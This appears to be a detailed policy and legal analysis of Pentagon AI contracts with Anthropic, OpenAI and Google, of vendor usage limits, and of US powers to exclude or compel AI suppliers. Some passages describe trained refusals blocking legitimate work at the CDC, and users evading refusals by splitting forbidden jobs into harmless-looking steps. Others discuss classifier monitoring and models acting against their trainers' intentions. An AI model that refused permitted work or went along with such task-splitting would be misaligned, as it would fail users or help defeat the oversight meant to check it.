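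OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. The sentences OpenAI quoted from the contract do not include this requirement. Brad Carson, a former undersecretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract. Carson is not neutral, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Publishing the clause would settle whether the contract contains it.

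It is also unclear whether the limits in OpenAI's contract would hold if the law changed. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that a later change would not loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), an essay by two founders of a legal technology company, addresses this question. The only rule cited with a date in the published text is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy", which most readers would take to mean whatever is in force at the time. Unpublished parts of the contract may rule out that reading.

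Google's reported terms are the weakest of the three. The company accepted that it has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Given that concession, the statement that the model "should not" serve certain purposes is closer to a shared hope than a duty. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The phrase about "appropriate human oversight" is also ambiguous. It could apply to weapons alone or to surveillance as well, and the second reading would allow mass surveillance with human oversight. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to both limits.

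### What "lawful" leaves open

"Any lawful use" places no limits on the military beyond the law's own, and the law gives it a lot of discretion over the two disputed uses.

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself can therefore comply with the directive. Its use is still subject to the laws of war, which no secretary can waive and which include the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

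Because the directive is a policy, a defence secretary can also change it without Congress. In the January memorandum, Hegseth told the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with his new approach. He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. It is unclear whether the board's authority extends to Directive 3000.09. Still, if a vendor relies on "Department policy" to limit how its model is used, its customer can change that limit.

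It is also unclear what human control means at the speed of the Iran campaign. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons. It argues that an operator with less time than that "can collapse into a rubber-stamping function". Five seconds is a very weak requirement, but it is more specific than anything in the published contracts.

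The gap in surveillance law comes from government purchases of commercial data. Phone apps and advertisers record where people go, and brokers sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told a senator's office in 2021 that it did not read the decision as covering data it bought commercially. On that reading, the agency may buy location records without a warrant even if it would need one to demand them from a phone company.

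For a long time, people had some protection from surveillance because no agency had enough analysts to go through billions of location records. A language model can help to sort those records, link them to other purchased data and write a profile of each person. Every step might be legal, though most people would probably call the result mass surveillance. Anthropic made this argument in the emails before the court, writing that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

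OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it. That is reassuring only if both sides mean the same thing by "surveillance". In intelligence law, the word often has a technical meaning, closer to intercepting communications than to analysing a purchased database. OpenAI evidently saw the problem, since the March addition explicitly addresses purchased data.

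### Words, training and people

A vendor that wants to forbid a use can write the limit into the contract, train the model to refuse, or keep its own staff and filters in place while the model is in use.

A contract term gives military lawyers a reason to object to a use in advance and gives the vendor grounds to stop supplying the model after a breach, but it cannot stop a particular request. A vendor that cannot see how the customer uses its model, as Anthropic could not with Claude Gov, will seldom learn of a breach. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but even a company that discovered a breach would hesitate to withdraw a model from an army at war over one violation.

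A model trained to refuse certain requests can do so when they are made, without anyone monitoring its use. The Pentagon evidently cares about these refusals. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), documents from the outlet's lawsuit show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the wording comes from a rejected draft. In its public account of the February deal, the company said it would not supply "guardrails off" models or remove key safeguards to improve performance.

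A model trained to refuse requests can judge them only from the text it is given. That text may not show whether the people in a list are Americans, or whether the coordinates the model produces will go to a planner or straight to a missile. A user can also split a forbidden job into steps that each look harmless. Refusals can also block legitimate work, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Trained refusals are probably best suited to requests that are clearly wrong from the text alone, which requests for the two disputed uses often are not.

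Monitoring can catch what the other methods miss, such as a pattern of ten thousand requests for location summaries about people in the same American city, where any single request would mean little. OpenAI says it runs a "safety stack" around its model that includes classifiers, which are programs that label prompts or answers by type. It can update the classifiers during the contract, and security-cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers are "in the loop". The company does not explain whether these employees can stop a use or only hear about it. They can see only what the Pentagon clears them to see, and they cannot take a classified problem to the press.

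The same employees are also responsible for making the system work better for the customer. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who reviewed the released contracts for The Intercept, was struck by how far engineers would be "working in lockstep" with the military on surveillance and targeting. People in that role may notice misuse early, but they may also come to see the customer's goals as their own.

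OpenAI also relies on a physical limit: it supplies the model only through the cloud. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need "edge" deployment, with the model running on the weapon itself. Cloud-only supply does rule out a drone that carries the model and keeps seeking targets after it loses radio contact, but a model in a data centre could still pick targets and send them to weapons over a network.

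OpenAI claims that its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement", including Anthropic's. That is fair if it means the number of mechanisms. The agreement forbids less than Anthropic's contract did, but it gives OpenAI a better chance of noticing a violation, whereas Anthropic had no way to check compliance. Google reportedly keeps the filters too, but adjusts them when the government asks, so the government controls the check on its own conduct.

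### The government's case

In a democracy, decisions about force belong to people voters can remove. The president commands the armed forces, Congress funds them and writes the laws they follow, and courts can hear complaints. Nobody elected Dario Amodei, a point Hegseth made harshly in February when he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

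The argument holds whatever one thinks of Anthropic's two limits. If another vendor with a large business in China forbade the use of its model in a war over Taiwan, many people who admire Anthropic's stand would be appalled. They would need a principle that permits one restriction and condemns the other, and a defence ministry cannot plan around the judgement that one company was right.

The second part of the case concerns planning. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues that a vendor able to withhold or condition its technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). A commander who is not sure whether a restriction covers the next task may avoid the tool just when it would help most. The problem grows with the number of vendors, because if one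 system combines three models with different prohibitions, the military has to obey all of them.

Anthropic's best answer is that a fixed limit is different from a veto, which is the power to stop an operation. Anthropic could not see operations, let alone stop them, and Amodei wrote publicly that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". When both sides know the limit in advance, the government can still do the prohibited thing with another model or with no model. Customers routinely accept such restrictions, for instance in software licences that exclude some uses.

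Michael's testimony gives some support to the government's charge that Anthropic held a veto. He told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as an offer of flexibility, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Both descriptions can be true, because allowing exceptions by telephone is more flexible than allowing none, but it also makes a wartime decision depend on an executive's approval. A vendor could better avoid the charge of holding a veto by setting rigid terms, though these will sometimes block a use it would have approved.

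The government's position on reliability of supply is less consistent. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would ordinary hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The Pentagon must therefore be able to trust the vendor. But if the danger is that a company could change a system's behaviour in the middle of a war, OpenAI's arrangement carries more of that danger than Claude Gov did, because OpenAI runs and updates the filters. The Pentagon still signed it, which suggests that officials objected more to the principle of a vendor setting limits, or to Anthropic's attitude, than to the technical risk.

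Defenders of the vendors also point out that elected control includes Congress, which did not write the January memorandum. Voters cannot judge classified uses they never hear about. The government can reply that congressional committees oversee classified programmes, while nobody oversees a company's decision about what to forbid. That reply is hard to rebut as a comparison of institutions.

The argument against letting developers decide is strongest when there are few suppliers. Google and OpenAI both say they oppose the same uses as Anthropic. If every frontier developer had turned those views into binding terms, a few company boards would in effect have set national policy on autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon found other vendors that accepted "lawful" as the standard, so this has not happened.

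### The vendors' case

Developers know things about their models that a customer does not. Language models can act against the intentions of the people who trained them, and the risk rises when they work with little supervision. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei wrote in January that the proposed limits "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that the company was not second-guessing military expertise. On this view, the weapons restriction is a technical limit, like the load limit on a crane.

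The Pentagon can answer that it knows the mission and routinely tests weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing before an autonomous system goes into use. The reliability argument also applies only while models are unreliable. If next year's model passes the tests, the vendor should drop the restriction or admit to having another reason for it. Amodei more or less conceded this in February when he spoke of what "today's technology" can safely do.

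The Pentagon's hurry weakens this answer. In the January memorandum, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely a model follows the goals people set for it. He also told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. A supplier whose customer says this has some reason to put a warning in the contract instead of a manual.

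Reliability explains much less of Anthropic's objection to surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but its main concern was that the model would work, and would let the government legally do something close to what lawmakers had meant to prevent. That is a political judgement, and the company has no special expertise in it. The government replies that Congress should close any gap in the law on data the government buys, because a company that does so itself is making policy for everyone. There are proposals to close the gap by statute.

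A usage term covers only one vendor's product, and the Pentagon remains free to do the same analysis with another. Setting such a term would be comparable to making law only if the vendor could stop the government from going elsewhere. A surveillance system that takes a month to build may also run for years before Congress acts, and a vendor that waits for the law will by then have helped to build it.

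The simplest argument for letting vendors set limits is that they don't have to sell to the military. Tom's Hardware reported that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Refusing a project restricts the military more than a usage policy does, because the company supplies nothing. If a company may refuse to sell entirely, it seems odd to forbid it from offering its product for most purposes and withholding it for two.

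Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business", but he objects to a vendor that becomes part of military systems and then keeps "a private veto over lawful operations". This is the best version of the government's reply, because it explains why a sale with restrictions can be worse for the buyer than no sale. An army that has spent a year building its routines around a model is more exposed to the vendor's veto than one that never had the model and made other plans.

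How much that should count depends on whether the limit came as a surprise and how long the buyer would need to switch. The Pentagon had notice of Anthropic's restrictions when it built its routines. Switching was a serious problem in March 2026, but most of the classified work had moved by September. As switching gets easier, a vendor's refusal becomes less like a veto, and it becomes harder to justify requiring every vendor to give up the right to refuse.

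## How can a government shut a vendor out?

A defence ministry that dislikes a vendor's terms can buy from someone else. It needs further legal powers to keep the vendor out of other agencies or other companies' products. The table lists several that US law provides, roughly from mildest to harshest. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) created both Section 4713 and the orders in the bottom row. The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington.

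| Tool | Trigger | Who decides | Vendor's right to answer | Reach | Where the vendor can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not awarding or renewing | The agency prefers another supplier or doubts the vendor's reliability | Contracting officer | No hearing | One contract | Losing bidders can protest to the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Termination for convenience | Ending the contract is "in the Government's interest" | Contracting officer | Notice, no hearing | One contract | Court of Federal Claims or a contract appeals board |
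| Suspension or debarment | Causes listed in regulations, such as fraud | A senior official at the agency | Notice and a formal chance to object | New contracts with all executive agencies | Federal district court |
| Section 3252 | Supply chain risk from an "adversary" | Secretary of defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | None in the statute | The Pentagon's national security systems, including subcontracts | Federal district court, with possible limits if the secretary restricts disclosure |
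| Section 4713 | Supply chain risk from "any person" | Head of any executive agency | 30 days to respond, which an agency can postpone in an emergency | That agency's technology purchases, including subcontracts | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |
| FASCSA order | The same risk, after an interagency council's recommendation | Secretary of homeland security, secretary of defense or director of national intelligence | 30 days to respond | Purchases and installed products, potentially across the government | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

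The ranking is rough because debarment covers more agencies than Section 3252 does. But a vendor can answer the charges before it is debarred, and debarment does not label it a possible route for sabotage.

### Buying elsewhere, cancelling and debarring

The Supreme Court held in 1940 that the government has broad freedom to choose its suppliers. Declining to renew a contract is the mildest way to shut a vendor out, and it is hard to challenge because an agency seldom has to explain the decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that the Pentagon could enforce an order, even one it had no power to give, by "quietly declining" to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it.

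A contracting officer must also find the winner of each contract "responsible", a test that includes integrity and business ethics. An agency that fails a company on this test without a hearing can violate the Constitution. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed in support of Anthropic, cites the case of Old Dominion, a dairy company. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit held that the government had violated the company's rights by damaging its reputation and business without notice or a chance to respond.

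Termination for convenience lets an agency end a contract even if the vendor has done nothing wrong. The vendor can normally recover the cost of its work so far, but not the profit it expected from the remaining work. If the vendor has broken the contract, the agency can terminate for cause, on worse terms for the vendor. In a developer's prototype agreement, the two sides mostly set the termination terms themselves. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists termination among the ordinary powers the Pentagon could have used, and the company accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors.

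Debarment makes a company ineligible for new federal contracts, generally for a fixed period. Suspension lasts as long as an investigation or lawsuit about the company's conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*. The causes listed in the regulations mostly concern dishonesty or failure to perform. They do not include refusing contract terms, but a catch-all covers other serious causes. Agencies may use debarment only to protect the government, not to punish. PubK's *Courts, Boards, & GAO* explains that the Court of Federal Claims has no jurisdiction over claims that an agency broke this rule, so a company has to sue in a district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions.

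### Why Congress wanted faster powers

Debarment is suited to a contractor that has cheated, but it is less useful against a foreign intelligence service that may have hidden code in a router, because a notice explaining the reasons for debarment could reveal what the government knows.

In 2010 a Senate report warned that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Pentagon open to attack, including through counterfeit or malicious code. Congress responded with the provision that is now Section 3252. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

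Eight years later, Congress was also worried about the rest of the government. According to Anthropic's brief, the Senate report on FASCSA cited as recent examples Kaspersky, a Russian security software company with alleged ties to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress had already restricted all three by name, but passing a separate statute for every suspect company would be slow. FASCSA gave the executive branch a standing procedure instead. Congress first set Section 4713 to expire after five years, then extended it to the end of 2033.

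Agencies seem to have used these powers rarely before 2026. Anthropic knew of no earlier public use of Section 4713 and knew of only one use of the wider Act, against a Swiss company that the Kremlin had praised for its service to Russia. Earlier uses of Section 3252 are harder to count because a secretary may keep the action largely confidential. The known targets all had alleged links to Russia or China, and none was a US company arguing about contract terms.

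### What Section 3252 allows

Section 3252 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, lets a secretary exclude a supplier when making a particular kind of purchase. Officials and judges speak of a supply chain risk "designation", but the operative text does not use that word. The Pentagon must first write supply chain risk into the specification, the scoring of bids or the contract. It can then reject a bidder that falls short, refuse consent for a subcontractor, or tell a prime contractor to leave a company out.

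Before excluding a vendor, the secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The secretary must also tell congressional committees which milder measures the Pentagon considered and why it rejected them. The statute gives the vendor no right to see the case against it beforehand. The California court supposed that Congress left out the usual hearing because most hostile adversaries are foreign and lack due process rights. US companies do have those rights, so following the statute may not be enough to exclude one lawfully.

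Congress loosened the procedure in December 2024. Until then, a secretary needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by the intelligence undersecretary. The acquisition chief also had to agree to the final decision. Congress replaced the recommendation with consultation and dropped the need for agreement. However, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), revised in July, still requires the recommendation, the intelligence assessment and the acquisition chief's agreement. These are useful checks, but the Pentagon could now remove them from its own rules without asking Congress.

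Section 3252 covers only national security systems. These include systems used for intelligence, weapons or command of military forces, and systems that hold classified information at all times. Routine business software for payroll, finance, logistics or personnel does not count unless it is classified. Maven, which helps direct strikes, almost certainly qualifies, but much of the office work on GenAI.mil probably does not. The section does not let a secretary exclude a vendor from other agencies or from a defence contractor's unrelated business.

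A secretary may also cite security grounds for withholding the reasons for an exclusion. In that case the statute rules out review "in a bid protest" before the Government Accountability Office "or in any Federal court". It is unclear whether this blocks every lawsuit or only bid protests. The question did not matter in Anthropic's case, because the government put its entire record on the court's public docket.

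### Section 4713 and FASCSA orders

Under Section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, the head of any executive agency can exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases. The procedure gives the vendor more protection than Section 3252 does:

1. The agency's acquisition chief and chief information officer jointly recommend action because of a "significant supply chain risk".
2. The agency notifies the vendor confidentially and gives it as much of the reasoning as security allows.
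3. The vendor has 30 days to respond.
4. The agency head decides in writing whether exclusion is necessary, whether milder measures would work, and which purchases the decision covers.
5. The agency informs Congress, and its head reviews the decision every year.

If "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the agency head can act first and give notice later. The agency may delay only as long as the emergency requires, and must then complete the skipped steps "as soon as practicable". Hegseth relied on this exception in March 2026. The exception is sensible during an attack, but it also lets an agency exclude a vendor before hearing from it.

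Section 4713 also covers far more technology than Section 3252. It includes all kinds of cloud computing and products with "embedded or incidental" information technology, which today means most equipment an agency buys. Agencies can exclude vendors in the same ways as under Section 3252, and can also declare a vendor not "responsible" because of supply chain risk, which makes it ineligible for the agency's prime contracts.

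FASCSA orders begin with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body whose chair comes from the White House budget office. Under the U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities*, the council recommends an order and gives the vendor 30 days to object. Where practicable, it also tells the vendor what steps could lead it to withdraw the recommendation. The secretary of homeland security can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the director of national intelligence for intelligence agencies. An exclusion order stops purchases, and a removal order takes installed products out of government systems. If all three officials issue exclusion orders, the result can be a government-wide ban, which GSA helps carry out by removing the vendor from shared contracts.

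One agency's decision can start this wider process. An agency must share information with the council when it has reason to believe a supplier poses a substantial risk, and the council can use that information to recommend wider orders.

Under the U.S. Code, vendors must challenge FASCSA orders and Section 4713 actions directly in the D.C. Circuit. The judges can overturn an action that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's authority, poorly supported or procedurally improper. They may see classified evidence that the vendor never sees. Section 3252 has no rule about where to sue, so a vendor that the Pentagon excludes under both Section 3252 and Section 4713 has to sue in two courts, which may reach different results on much the same evidence.

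### Two definitions of supply chain risk

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 and FASCSA orders |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they may do it to | A national security system | Nearly any information technology, or the information on it |
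| For what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the technology or information |

Congress did not define "adversary" in Section 3252. The word suggests an enemy, though not necessarily a foreign one. "Any person" plainly includes American companies and their employees. "Extract data" also covers a supplier that secretly copies a customer's files and leaves the system working perfectly.

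The hardest word to interpret in Section 4713's definition is "manipulate". To "subvert" a system is to work against its owner, but an engineer can manipulate a machine with good intentions. Read very literally, the definition would cover any vendor whose product is designed to deny the customer some function, such as software that locks when a licence expires or a language model trained to refuse certain requests. Congress can hardly have meant to treat every such product as a security threat. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", limit the definition to covert, hostile acts. The history supports this reading, but legislators often choose broader words than the problem they are addressing requires, and courts have disagreed about how broadly to read these words.

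Congress explicitly barred agencies from using Section 4713 or a FASCSA order against an otherwise qualified supplier "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership". It included no similar protection for a vendor that openly disagrees with the government, probably because nobody in 2018 thought one was necessary.

### How exclusion travels down the supply chain

An agency can exclude a company further down the supply chain through contract clauses that the prime contractor accepts and passes on to its own suppliers. In October 2023 the Department of Defense, GSA and NASA added such clauses through an interim rule, *Implementation of Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) Orders* (2023). A bidder must check for exclusion orders that apply and disclose any prohibited product it would supply or use. If it wins, it must keep prohibited products out of its work under the contract.

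The government is now rewriting these rules. Its new text, *FAR Overhaul*, moves the main prohibitions into a single clause, 52.240-91, and defines a "source" as a supplier "at any tier". A model developer can therefore count as a source even if it sells to a software company that sells to the prime contractor. The government first made the changes through agency-level waivers of the old rules, then formally proposed them in June 2026, according to the blog Inside Government Contracts.

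When officials issue a new order during a contract, the programme office decides whether the contract needs to include it. If so, the contracting officer should change the contract within six months or record why that was impossible. An agency can ask for a waiver if, for example, an order would disrupt a critical mission. The Pentagon's March 2026 instructions on Anthropic were much stricter about exceptions. TechNet's brief reports that only the chief information officer could grant a temporary exemption, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". Contractors had 180 days to confirm in writing that they had complied, but some told the trade groups that officials wanted answers within days or weeks.

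The standard clause may not apply to a Section 4713 action, although TechNet treats it as if it does. The clause covers "FASCSA orders", which the new rules define as orders from the three officials who act on the council's recommendations. An agency acting under Section 4713 may instead have to rely on other contract terms, or direct each prime contractor to exclude the supplier. For a contractor with dozens of contracts, this could determine which ones it has to change and when.

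Debarment also restricts subcontracts, but less strictly. A contractor generally may not give a debarred company a new subcontract worth more than $45,000. It can still buy commercial off-the-shelf products from that company and make other exceptions for a compelling reason.

Congress has gone further against some Chinese companies. Agencies may not contract with a business that uses certain Huawei or ZTE equipment as an important part of its systems, even if the equipment has nothing to do with government work. Another law stops the Pentagon from contracting with a company that employs a lobbyist who also works for a listed Chinese military company. In July 2026 a court made the Pentagon temporarily suspend that rule for lobbyists who work for Alibaba. Congress can evidently write laws that cover a contractor's unrelated dealings, but neither Section 3252 nor Section 4713 contains comparable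 language.

### One company, two products

Suppose a software company uses an excluded model to help write two products. One is a mission-planning program that the Army runs on a classified network. The other schedules appointments for private hospitals. Neither product contains the model or connects to its developer.

If the Pentagon had only cancelled its own contract with the developer, the software company could have carried on as before. Debarment would probably have changed little either, because an ordinary coding subscription is likely to qualify as an off-the-shelf product.

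Section 3252 could affect the Army program, because the program is part of a national security system. The Pentagon could tell the company to exclude the developer as a subcontractor. It is less clear that the Pentagon could also forbid the company's engineers to use the model as a tool. The Pentagon's regulation does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract", which seems to describe a coding assistant the engineers chose for themselves. The Pentagon could argue that if the model wrote much of the program, the model's output is part of what the Army is buying.

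Section 4713 gives the Pentagon a stronger argument because it also covers software with "incidental" technology. TechNet writes that contractors must ask whether Claude is "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract". On that reading, the engineers would have to stop using Claude for the Army program, and the company would have to confirm that they had stopped.

The code that contractors have already written with Claude is a harder problem. According to TechNet, contractors often cannot tell which lines Claude helped to write, and cannot cleanly remove them. The finished code runs without the model, so the AI developer cannot switch it off. The model could have introduced a hidden flaw, but so could a human programmer, and the Army can test for flaws in either case. A careful review therefore makes more sense than a complete rewrite, but a contracting officer who wants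 proof that nothing from the model remains may not accept a review.

None of these powers apply to the hospital product as long as only private hospitals buy it. If a military hospital bought it, Section 3252 would probably still not apply, because appointment scheduling is a routine business use, but a Pentagon-wide action under Section 4713 could. A civilian agency such as the Department of Veterans Affairs would come under an order from the secretary of homeland security or its own Section 4713 action. Hegseth's February order to end all "commercial activity" with Anthropic would have covered even the private sales, but the government later conceded that the order had no statutory basis.

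The company might stop using the model for both products anyway. Its engineers may share code between them, and keeping two sets of tools apart costs money and can cause mistakes. TechNet reports that replacing Claude would take some companies at least six months, though the trade groups had reason to stress the difficulty. Once a company has replaced the model in its Army work, it has little reason to keep the old one for its hospital customers. The developer could then lose civilian business that officials had no power to forbid.

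## Can a government force a vendor to supply or change a model?

A military that still wants a vendor's model gains little by excluding the vendor. To compel supply, the US government would probably use the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use in February 2026 as an alternative to designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found the two threats inconsistent, since an order under the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The threats are not quite contradictory, because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts. Hegseth chose the designation, so the court did not have to decide how far the Act reaches.

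### What a priority order can demand

Title I of the Act lets the president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. The Pentagon does this routinely for ships, aircraft and missiles. It puts a priority rating on the order, and the contractor passes the rating on to its own suppliers. The government still has to pay, and the Act does not let it impose a price.

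Commerce Department regulations allow a company to refuse a rated order in a few situations, including when the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment" or when the company does not supply the item. Commerce can override both exceptions. A company may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one, or attach different terms.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the military cannot get it otherwise without causing hardship in the civilian market. But the statute requires these findings only for orders that control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", so an order for one military customer would probably not need them.

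Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives would care about the prison term. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. If the company defied it, the judge could hold the company in contempt and impose much larger fines.

In return, a supplier cannot be held liable for damages for anything it did to comply with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A hospital chain whose AI service slowed down because the Pentagon took the capacity would have a weak claim against the developer. This immunity does not cover the supplier's own losses. After the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, settled with veterans, they asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States*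 (1996) that the Act gives immunity from such claims but no right to reimbursement.

The Defense Production Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Congress moved the expiry date from 30 September in a stopgap spending bill, which the president signed on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. A few provisions, including the protection from damages, never expire. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists them by section number.

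A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill, H.R. 7688, that would extend the Act to 2031 and narrow Title I. Under the bill, the president could issue priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would restrain a president less than it seems to, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority and dozens are usually in effect. As of mid-August, the Congressional Research Service knew of no matching Senate bill.

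### More capacity, fewer limits, fewer refusals

Suppose the Pentagon already uses a model on a classified network and wants twice the computing capacity for it during a war. This is close to what Congress designed the Act for, because the product exists, the vendor sells it and other customers are competing for the same supply. A vendor would probably fail if it argued that access to a model is neither a "material" nor a "service" as the Act defines them, because the definitions are broad and courts tend to defer to the president on military supply. President Biden set a partial precedent in 2023 when he used the Act's separate information-gathering power to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

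The vendor has a better case for refusing if the Pentagon wants a model it has never sold. The Commerce regulations let a company refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use, provided the company has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. Here too, Commerce could direct the company to accept the order.

Suppose the Pentagon orders the same model but strikes out the usage policy. The developer's engineers would not have to change anything, since the restrictions on Claude Gov existed only in the contract. The government would argue that its power to require "acceptance" of an order lets it require the developer to accept the order as written. Otherwise, a steelmaker could defeat any priority order by adding a clause that bars the use of its steel in tanks.

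The vendor would answer that Congress let the president put government orders ahead of others but said nothing about changing the terms of sale. A usage policy that applies to every customer looks like a regularly established term. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were also looser than its commercial ones, so it was hardly treating military orders worse. The vendor seems to have the stronger position on the regulations alone. But Commerce can override the relevant exception, and a court would then have to decide what the statute means by "acceptance". That question is open, and a judge who worries about the steelmaker could easily side with the government.

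A free speech claim would add little in this second case. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a law that denied them federal money unless they admitted military recruiters. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that it regulated what the schools did and left them free to say what they liked about the military. A developer that had to supply its model without restrictions could likewise keep criticising the uses it objected to.

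The government would find it hardest to defend an order to retrain a model so that it refuses fewer requests. The vendor would say that it does not supply such a product, and that a power to put government orders first is not a power to demand new kinds of work. The government could reasonably reply that defence contractors routinely make things to specification, and that the Act covers any company the president finds "capable" of filling the order. In March 2020, President Trump directed his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, which a car company does not normally sell. However, GM had already started preparing to build them with a ventilator manufacturer, and it did not fight the order in court.

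Forced retraining also raises a serious question of compelled speech, which ordering ventilators did not. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express things they do not believe. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding sites with a message she opposed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expressive. A developer can argue that it makes the same kind of choice when it trains a model to refuse, because it decides what its product will and will not say.

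The government would answer that a model on a classified network is a tool, and that nobody would mistake a target list for the developer's opinion. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Whether an order compels speech may depend on its purpose. An order to make a model argue for policies its developer opposes would look much more like compelled speech than an order to stop it from rejecting routine medical questions from army doctors, which looks like a product specification.

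An order to retrain a model could also be hard to enforce. The Act excludes contracts of employment, so the president cannot order particular engineers to do the work, and they could resign. A company that complied grudgingly might deliver a worse model, and the Pentagon would have trouble showing that this was deliberate. The Pentagon might prefer to retrain the model itself, but it would then need the weights.

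### Apple, Yahoo and the steel mills

The closest precedent for an order to change a model is the FBI's dispute with Apple. After the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, investigators had an attacker's locked iPhone, which could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn this feature off and let the FBI try passcodes quickly. The order rested on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work.

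Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, so it objected mostly on principle. It argued that Congress had never given courts this power, that code is speech, and that building a tool for one phone would lead to demands to unlock many more. In a separate case, a judge in Brooklyn agreed with Apple that the 1789 act did not give courts that power. The FBI then paid an outside party to open the San Bernardino phone and dropped its request in March, before any higher court could rule.

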